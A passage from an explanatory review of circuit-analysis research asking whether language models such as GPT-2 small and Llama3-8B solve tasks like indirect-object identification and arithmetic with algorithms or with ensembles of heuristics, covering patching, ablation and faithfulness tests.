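# Algorithms or Heuristics? What Circuit Analyses of Natural-Language Tasks Show About Language Models

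## Circuits, algorithms and heuristics in language models

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights to improve these predictions, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover that procedure from the weights and the network's internal activity. Much of this research studies circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carry out a particular behavior.

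Finding a circuit does not by itself show what kind of procedure it carries out. The procedure may be an algorithm, which here means a short sequence of steps with intermediate results, applied in the same way across a task's inputs. Column addition is an example. It may instead be a heuristic ensemble, or bag of heuristics, which consists of many partial rules, each triggered by some input pattern, whose contributions add up to the answer. The difference affects how far a model can be trusted on untested cases. An algorithm should keep working on unfamiliar inputs, but partial rules may not cover them, and a good score on familiar inputs will not reveal those gaps.

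Researchers have studied whether language models use algorithms or heuristics in a few structured linguistic tasks: picking the right name in a sentence, recalling a fact, making a verb agree with its subject, chaining two facts and planning a rhyme. It helps to first understand the basic parts, the experimental tools and two examples from outside language that show what an algorithm and a heuristic look like.

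### The parts of a transformer

All the models discussed here are transformers, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early and modest OpenAI model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary".

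Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is converted to a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every later component reads from the stream and adds to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies a transformed version of the information there to the current position, in proportion to the weights. If a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary", it can carry that name to the position where the model makes its prediction.

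An MLP works within one position. It consists of neurons, thousands per layer in larger models. Each neuron measures how well the current residual stream matches a stored pattern and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. Researchers therefore often describe a neuron as a small rule that pushes the stream in a particular direction when a pattern is present. Many properties do not correspond to single neurons, though. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, possibly spread over many neurons, that tends to represent one recognizable property, such as "this name has already occurred".

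After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token, in this case "Mary" minus "John". Because a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, a logit difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John".

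### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see what depends on it. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a typical output as a sort of constant, so a zero disturbs them even when the component carried nothing relevant. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. It removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever stays constant, so the choice of set determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name belongs at a certain point but not that one name occurs twice. Resample ablation inserts the component's output from a single other input,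 so the inserted values are realistic but carry that input's content.

Patching uses the same operation for a different purpose. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the example sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John", and saves one activation from that run. She then copies it into a run on the original sentence. If the output shifts from "Mary" toward "John", the activation carried information that decides between the names. If nothing happens, the result is harder to read, since another component may have carried the same information in parallel. (Path patching, a refinement, restricts the swap to chosen routes between components.)

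Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when the researcher ablates everything outside it. A common formula is

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

where the score might be the logit difference. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3, faithfulness is 0.75. Wang and colleagues added two further checks, completeness and minimality, which concern missing parts and idle ones. None of these numbers identifies the procedure. A lookup table covering every tested prompt would have a faithfulness of 1.

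### Telling an algorithm from an ensemble

Wang and colleagues describe a three-step algorithm that would solve the example sentence: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. An ensemble of heuristics might also reach "Mary" by combining several rules, such as one that favors the first name in the text and another that disfavors the name nearest the final verb. The two hypotheses lead to different expectations.

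| What to check | Expected of an algorithm | Expected of a heuristic ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | Some activation holds a partial result, such as "John is the repeated name". Swapping in another value changes the answer in the way the later steps dictate. | No single partial result stands between input and answer. Swaps shift the scores by degrees. |
| Steps | The same components do the same job on every input of the task. | Different inputs trigger different components. |
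| Errors | Errors are rare, or trace back to one faulty step. | Errors follow input patterns: they gather where rules are weak, missing or in conflict. |
| Single parts | One component or group suffices for a step, and without it the task fails everywhere. | No part suffices. Removing one costs some accuracy, mostly on the inputs it covers. |

A real model can match the left column in one row and the right column in another, mainly because the two descriptions can apply at different levels. For example, a model might follow an algorithm, computing a definite intermediate result that later components use, but carry out each step with an ensemble of many specialized neurons whose contributions are summed.

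Redundancy can also make an algorithm look like a collection of heuristics. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the correct name only after the usual heads are ablated. Ablating the usual heads therefore does less damage than one would expect of an essential step. If the backup heads do the same job in the same way, the model is still using the same algorithm. Parts that handle different inputs by different rules would be evidence against a single algorithm, so researchers have to examine what the backup heads do as well as count them.

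The errors row needs similar care, because errors that follow a pattern can come from a structured process. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication mistakes, cites a model of long addition in which wrong answers tend to be off by one because noise in a single quantity, an internal carry signal, pushes it across a digit boundary.

### The algorithmic pole: addition on a clock face

The clearest algorithm anyone has recovered from a transformer comes from a toy model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, sums wrap around at 113, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

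The procedure they found turns addition into rotation. The model's embedding, the table that converts tokens into vectors, represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The attention heads and MLP then combine the two inputs through the school identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and its counterpart for the sine. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when *c* is correct.

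The model does this at five frequencies in parallel (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. Only the correct answer scores high at all five, though a wrong answer can score almost as high at a single frequency. For example, a candidate that misses the correct answer by 8 scores 0.998 at *k* = 14 but −0.99 at *k* = 35.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's activations. A simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained most of the activity in each of 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing the real activations with the formula's values raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 3%. When they restricted the MLP's output to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those ten directions, the model did worse than uniform guessing.

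So this network computes a definite intermediate result, the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), and applies the same steps to every pair. It also has five parallel components whose outputs add up, a trait the table lists under ensembles. The label "algorithm" still fits because all five follow one formula and each covers every input.

During training, the small network first memorized its training pairs. The rotation circuit then formed between roughly epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so for thousands of epochs the network contained both a general method and a store of memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low during this period and jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers.

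Nanda and colleagues caution that their model was small and solved one simple task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use more circuits on harder tasks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work showed that changes in training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms even for the same modular addition task.

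### The ensemble pole: arithmetic in Llama3-8B

Ordinary language models also do arithmetic, without being trained specifically for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four such models, chiefly Llama3-8B, an openly released model from Meta with eight billion weights. Its example prompt is "226 − 68 =", and the answer is 158. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt has four tokens and the answer has one.

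The researchers patched each attention head and MLP with its activation from an unrelated prompt, such as 21 + 17, and recorded how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. The MLPs mattered much more than the attention heads, only a few of which mattered, and those copied information about a number or the operator to the final position. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream could recover the answer with high accuracy only at the final position and only from layer 16 on, about halfway through the model, which places the arithmetic in the later MLPs. When the researchers mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Faithfulness is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, which is a lenient proxy for accuracy because the ratio stays close to 1 when a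 wrong answer's logit is only slightly higher than the correct answer's.

Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as 226 being even. Each relevant neuron slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158. A range rule alone leaves 31 candidates, and adding a rule that favors results ending in 8 narrows them to three.

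To see how general this was, the researchers defined categories of rule, such as ranges, remainders, digit patterns and identical operands. They counted a neuron as a heuristic if its strongest inputs overlapped enough with those a rule would predict, and classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation this way. When they knocked out all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on prompts the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. When they knocked out neurons whose rules matched a particular prompt, accuracy fell far more than when they knocked out the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

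This is strong evidence for an ensemble on two rows of the table. Different prompts depend on different neurons, and no single type of rule is indispensable. The model's errors fit an ensemble less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail where too few rules applied, but the prompts it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average than those it got right. The total push toward the correct token was slightly weaker when the model answered wrongly, but that could happen under almost any mechanism.

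The researchers acknowledge that their classification is also limited because people chose the categories after looking at the neurons. And because Llama3-8B processes 226 as one token, it can't readily use the digit-by-digit method that people use. A model that processes each digit separately might use a different method from Llama3-8B's.

### Rotation again, in pretrained models

About three months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gave an account of the same behavior that points to the opposite conclusion. It studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues had also examined the first two models, among others.

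Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models they studied represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, all numbers that end in the same digit share a position. When GPT-J adds *a* and *b*, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the last token position, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. They call this the "Clock" algorithm, after the earlier result on modular addition.

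In their main causal test, they took a sum the model had got right, changed its first number, and patched in a fitted helix for the original number in place of its real activation. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation. The helix therefore captures most of the information about a number that the model uses for addition.

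The evidence is weak for the addition step itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed helices for the inputs *a* and *b* and for the output *a* + *b*, but could not isolate the operation that combines them. They acknowledge that the Clock may be "one method of an ensemble". The sum's helix also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

Some of the disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues is over vocabulary. They call a neuron that activates whenever the sum is even a remainder heuristic, while the other paper describes it as reading the period-2 circle. Both accounts predict neurons with periodic patterns, so counting them cannot settle the dispute. It could be settled by testing whether the model forms a single intermediate representation of the sum that later components use regardless of the task.

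In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found a small subspace of the residual stream at layer 18 that contains the sum, and patched it between tasks. When they patched the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they patched activations from month questions into addition problems, the model output the plain sum, such as 14, in over 60% of examples, counting those where the output was 100 too high, such as 114. The model first adds in ordinary base ten, then converts 14 into February.

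The experiment also shows where some errors arise. On month questions that Llama3.1-8B gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, as an algorithm with one faulty step would.

The addition step itself, however, looks more like a collection of partial contributors. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These neurons fall into separate clusters, and each cluster handles the sum at one period. Rewriting the periodic features also changed the answer, but only after the researchers scaled them up tenfold, which suggests that later layers use other information as well. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have described a related split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one pathway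 for the rough size of a sum and another for its fine detail.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied heuristic neurons in three Llama-3 models. They identified the important neurons separately for bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found a common core. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. However, the successful run had already reached the right answer, so late-layer neurons may simply have carried that answer across. The result still shows that the formats share the machinery that produces the output, so these neurons are not heuristics tied to a single format.

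For addition, the evidence favors a mixture of algorithm and heuristics, in which many components each contribute part of an intermediate sum that researchers can move from one task to another. This interpretation relies heavily on studies of Llama models and small numbers, and researchers have not agreed on it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists support for both the heuristic and the structured accounts and calls a unified understanding an open problem. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) warns about inferring mechanism from geometry, since models with similar periodic representations of numbers can still differ fundamentally in how those representations function.

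### A board game that fits both descriptions

Othello is a second mixed case, and its rules are fully known. Players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces, which then change color. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random legal games, without being given the rules or shown a board.

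OthelloGPT nevertheless has an intermediate result, the state of the board, that researchers can change. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount that simple linear classifiers can recover from its activations whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's, with over 99% accuracy from the end of layer four. Editing the activations to represent a different board changes the predicted moves accordingly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that all seven language models they trained on the game came to represent the board layout.

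The heuristic reading concerns how the model computes that board and gets from it to a move. The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes many local rules. One rule, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the latest move was A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the mistake. Other neurons detect particular lines of pieces that make one particular move legal. The researchers saw a link between these heuristics and the model's rate of illegal predictions, about 0.01%, since a simple program for the game would make none. They could not rule out that a compact algorithm operates alongside the rules.

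Later work supports part of this. Singh and colleagues fitted short decision trees, essentially chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the 2,048 neurons of layer 5. The trees accounted well for 913 of the neurons, less than half. Ablating the neurons tied to one line pattern did several times more damage to predictions that depended on the pattern than to comparable predictions that did not.

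In a comment on the 2024 report, a reader makes the best case against taking many local rules as proof that there is no algorithm. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and does much of its work in parallel. OthelloGPT has eight layers, while the obvious way to reconstruct a board is to replay up to 60 moves in order. Any procedure that fits into eight layers has to do many checks at once, and a standard parallel circuit for addition also looks like a mass of unconnected local operations when examined gate by gate. The commenter proposes calling a list of checks an algorithm if some short description generates the whole list. The ideal list for Othello easily meets this criterion, because one rule of the game generates all 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. The trained model's list meets it less clearly because it has misfires and gaps.

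### Why the linguistic tasks lie in between

Researchers who study modular addition or Othello train a model on that task alone and can compute every correct answer. For addition, they can also run every possible input. Studies of language tasks lack most of these advantages. The models learned from large, general collections of text, so the heads and neurons in a circuit also serve many other purposes. The inputs are fairly ordinary English, and the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Some tasks also have no rule to discover. Nothing in a person's name determines where she was born, so a model that recalls the birthplace must have stored it.

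Researchers can study these tasks with ablation and patching because the tasks are simplified in two ways. First, the prompts follow one template or a few similar ones, so researchers can change one name or noun and leave the rest alone. Wang and colleagues, for example, generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Second, the outcome is easy to check, usually because it is a single token or, for rhyme, because the line either ends on a suitable word or does not. Free-running text follows no such template, and its outcome is harder to check because it has many acceptable continuations and no obvious wrong answer whose score could be subtracted from the right one's.

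The simplifications also bias which tasks get studied. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task partly because an interpretable algorithm can solve it, and a search that starts from such tasks will find algorithms more often than one that starts from arbitrary text. Templates can also hide whether a model uses a narrow rule or a general method. If every test sentence introduces two names and then repeats one of them, a rule that works only for that arrangement will give the same answers as a general method for tracking who is who.

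## Tracing attention heads by hand: indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect-object identification because the missing name is the recipient, or indirect object, in the second clause, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The 15 templates describe slightly different scenes, such as two people commuting, or two people having a long argument and one saying something to the other. The researchers filled in names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a handmade list of 20 common words. All the names and words are single tokens. Each template has two versions, which differ in the order of the first two names.

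GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name scored higher than the repeated one in 99.3% of cases, and the mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, though. Much of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not account for. The study therefore explains how the model selects one of the two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

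Wang and colleagues traced this selection to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. They worked backward from the output, searching at each stage for the heads that fed into the ones they had already found.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching is too blunt for this search, because a head's output can reach the prediction by many routes. A head in layer 7 might affect the output directly, or it might change what a head in layer 9 attends to. Path patching isolates one route. It needs an original sentence, a corrupted copy with three unrelated names, a sender (one attention head) and a receiver (an input to some later heads, or the final residual stream). It has five steps:

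1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Begin a new run on the original sentence. Give the sender its output from the corrupted sentence, and freeze every other head at its original output.
3. Let the MLPs and normalization layers recompute as usual during this run.
4. Record the value that arrives at the receiver.
5. Run the model on the original sentence once more, insert only the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference measures how much the route matters.

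Freezing the other heads blocks indirect paths through them. The MLPs stay active, however, so a "direct" path can include an MLP that transforms the sending head's output, and the method attributes the result to that head. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

### From the output back to the first "John"

Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. When Wang and colleagues used the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. At the final "to", these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The more attention they put on a name, the more they raise its logit (the correlation is above 0.81).

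To see whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key, a vector computed at each earlier position. It then copies a third vector, the value, from the positions that match best. GPT-2's attention only reaches backward, so the key at "Mary" cannot reflect that "John" occurs again later. The selection has to come from the query at the end of the sentence.

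Wang and colleagues found four heads by path patching into the name movers' queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) because the heads normally reduce attention to the subject's name. The heads act at the final position and direct about half of their own attention to the second "John".

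### Where the name was and which name it was

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid ("John"), or a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid (where the repeated name first occurred, regardless of which name it is). Normal sentences contain both signals, so Wang and colleagues built variants to separate them.

Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") reverses the position signal and keeps the token signal. Replacing the names with random ones, without moving them, keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Making Mary the giver reverses both. The researchers took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each variant, patched them into the original sentence and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

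| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more. Whenever the two signals conflict, the answer follows the position signal, though by a smaller margin than when they agree. The numbers come close to a simple sum,

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

where *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal. The average error of this formula is 7% of the normal logit difference.

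The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two "Johns" rather than their absolute positions in the text. When the researchers patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same gap, the logit difference rose only from 3.56 to 3.57.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so some earlier component must already have stored the position of the first "John" there. By path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, Wang and colleagues found four earlier heads that do this. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John".

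Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, a type that earlier research had found to continue repeated sequences. They depend on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, which record at "went" that the preceding word was "John". When "John" occurs again, an induction head matches it to this record and attends to "went". In a repeated passage, this would help the model predict "went" next. In this circuit, the same attention pattern supplies the location of the first "John", although Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode it.

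Patching confirmed that the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal presumably comes directly from the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads already attend to.

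These early heads have the same attention patterns outside the task. Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. The model therefore detects the repeated name with a general mechanism for detecting repeated tokens.

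Three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. The attention of these three is more diffuse. The researchers suggest that the three heads amplify the position signal, but this remains a hypothesis.

### The stated algorithm beside the heads

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements their three-step algorithm. The heads match its steps only loosely:

| Stated step | Heads | What the heads do |
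|---|---|---|
| Find all the names | Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | Detect at the second "John" that this token has occurred before, and record where |
| Remove the repeated name | S-inhibition heads | Bring that record to the final position, where it lowers attention to "John" |
| Output the remaining name | Name movers | Copy the name that still receives the most attention |

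The first row is the poorest match, since no head in the circuit compiles a list of names. Finding one was unnecessary because mean ablation preserved whatever marks a position as containing a name, so the name movers had that information without any head in the circuit supplying it.

The circuit also has no head that identifies a recipient, despite the name of the task. Roughly, its heads detect that a token has occurred before, pass on the position of its first occurrence, and copy a name from a different position. This picks out the indirect object only because the templates introduce two names and repeat one, so it should be less reliable on prompts that repeat both.

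### Heads that push against the right answer

Patching two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, whereas patching the name movers lowered it. These two heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of any name they attend to. After Wang and colleagues had removed 11.10 from the circuit, also removing 10.7 raised the circuit's logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. They called the two heads negative name movers and speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

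In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come next because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

Part of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated which tokens the head would suppress if it attended to a given token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. They also calculated which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token.

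They then removed everything the head does except lowering the model's predictions of tokens it attended to, and kept that effect only where the model was already predicting those tokens strongly. This stripped-down head reproduced 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's output across web text. The account does not predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing add in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that head 11.10 also suppresses copying, to a lesser extent.

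According to McDougall and colleagues, the behavior of the negative heads in the name task depends entirely on the name movers. The negative heads lower "Mary" because the name movers have just raised it. They apply the same general correction to whatever the model is about to copy. This rules out one heuristic reading of the circuit, in which the negative heads follow a competing rule that favors "John".

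### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. One test was of faithfulness, which they measured as the gap between the full model's mean logit difference and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the right answer. Each one alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that lists only one is incomplete. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. If *F* is the mean logit difference, *M* the model, *C* the circuit and *K* any set of heads in the circuit, then

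incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every choice of *K*. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices, so Wang and colleagues tried a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. It did badly when they used a greedy search, which builds up a set one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The worst set reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. A discrepancy that large means the circuit and the model can differ almost as much as success and failure.

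The greedy search found sets that mix heads from several classes. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not interpret these combinations, so the search did not reveal what was missing.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to have a purpose. For each head, there should be some set *K* of other heads such that removing the head after removing *K* noticeably changes the circuit's score. All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient because the researchers could choose *K* separately for each head, and the smallest effects were about 1% of the model's logit difference.

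The figures for whole groups are more informative. Removing all four S-inhibition heads reduced the circuit's logit difference to 0.24. Removing the three duplicate-token heads, including the diffuse one, reduced it to 0.60, and removing the four induction heads reduced it to 0.97. The duplicate-token and induction heads, which provide two ways of locating the first "John", are therefore poor substitutes for each other, at least when the heads outside the circuit are ablated.

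Faithfulness by itself proves little, as a simpler circuit shows. Wang and colleagues assembled 13 of the heads, leaving out the negative name movers, the three diffuse heads and the backup heads. This circuit's score differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, probably because it omits both heads that raise the score and heads that lower it, so the omissions partly cancel. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the small circuit and the model showed that the circuit was incomplete, because the model kept working where the circuit failed. Under the greedy search, the small and full circuits did about equally badly.

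### What the account leaves out

The circuit's largest omission is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left all 12 running when they tested the circuit, so the 87% measures the performance of the 26 heads and the MLPs together. In a separate experiment, they ablated the MLPs one at a time. Only the first mattered much, and without it the model favored the wrong name. But when they kept the first and ablated the other 11 together, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

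The first MLP may matter because it completes the representation of each token. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective embedding, the form in which later heads read a token. The role of the other 11 MLPs is unclear. They might perform a step of this task in a redundant way, or removing them might disrupt general processing that all the heads rely on.

Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found that a small number of heads again affect the output directly. But some of these heads do not attend to the two names, which suggests more complicated behavior than in GPT-2 small.

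Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, have since tested the sorting of heads into classes without relying on human descriptions. They swapped weights between pairs of heads in the circuit, reasoning that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable, and measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions. They then scored how well the published classes group interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. The name mover 10.0 was closer to the other name movers than to heads of other classes. These results support the classes, though 0.21 is far from a clean separation.

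Haklay and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about the labels assigned to heads. Earlier researchers had described one head in another model's circuit for the same task as a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of general text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An AI system's agreement with a label is also weak confirmation, because the system may be recalling published work. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the GPT-2 circuit's heads and their functions from memory.

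### Several functions inside one head

Treating a head as one unit with one job may be too coarse. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part, or singular direction, responds to one pattern in the input and contributes separately to the result. The matrix that sets a GPT-2 head's attention has 64 of these directions. The researchers gave every direction in the model's heads and MLPs a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to reproduce the model's predictions using as few directions as possible.

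On the name task, about 9% of the directions were enough to match the full model's output exactly in 77% of cases. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified tended to keep high weights, so the two methods broadly agree on which heads matter.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, a name mover. One direction in its attention matrix separates names from actions, with average scores of 3.52 for words like "Mary" and −4.44 for words like "gave". On a second direction, names score highly wherever they occur, often higher at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. A third direction responds almost only to the first token of the text.

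The two name-related directions could help fill the gap in the first step of the stated algorithm, since they would steer the head toward names before the S-inhibition heads influence which one it copies. The name mover's attention would then be a sum of partial cues, with preferences for names and for first mentions both favoring "Mary" over other words. The evidence is only suggestive, because Ahmad and colleagues labeled the directions by which words score highly on them, and they acknowledge that their method does not establish each direction's causal role.

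### The same task in a tiny network

A network built only for this task can solve it with a much simpler mechanism. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the sentences to symbols: a start marker, two names, one of those names again, and an end marker, where the network must produce the name that was not repeated. The networks had no MLPs or normalization layers.

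With one layer and one head, a network gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With one layer and two heads, it answered perfectly. The first head copies both names from the start of the sequence. The second mostly adds the difference between the correct name and the repeated one. If the heads did exactly this, their sum for the example sentence would be

("Mary" + "John") + ("Mary" − "John") = 2 × "Mary"

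and "John" would cancel out. The trained network only approximates this, because the second head's output also contains some of the sum of the two names.

Both heads in this network work at the same time and the output adds their contributions, whereas GPT-2 small has a chain in which one head's result determines what a later head attends to. A chain did develop when Adhikari trained a network with two layers of one head each. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's query reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing its contribution to the value reduced it by about 93%.

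Adhikari argues that circuits in large pretrained models may be overly complex because those models have to perform many tasks. The experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that GPT-2 small needs a more complex circuit because it has to handle sentences of varying length with other words between the names, while the small network always receives the names in the same three places. When Adhikari removed the small network's information about position, its accuracy fell to about 70%.

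The test of the small network is also weak. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that the network would handle a combination of names it had never seen. The experiment does show that a network can give the right answer on every input without passing an intermediate result from one step to the next. Accuracy on the name task is therefore no evidence that a model uses a multistep algorithm, and evidence for one in GPT-2 small has to come from interventions.

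### How far this is an algorithm

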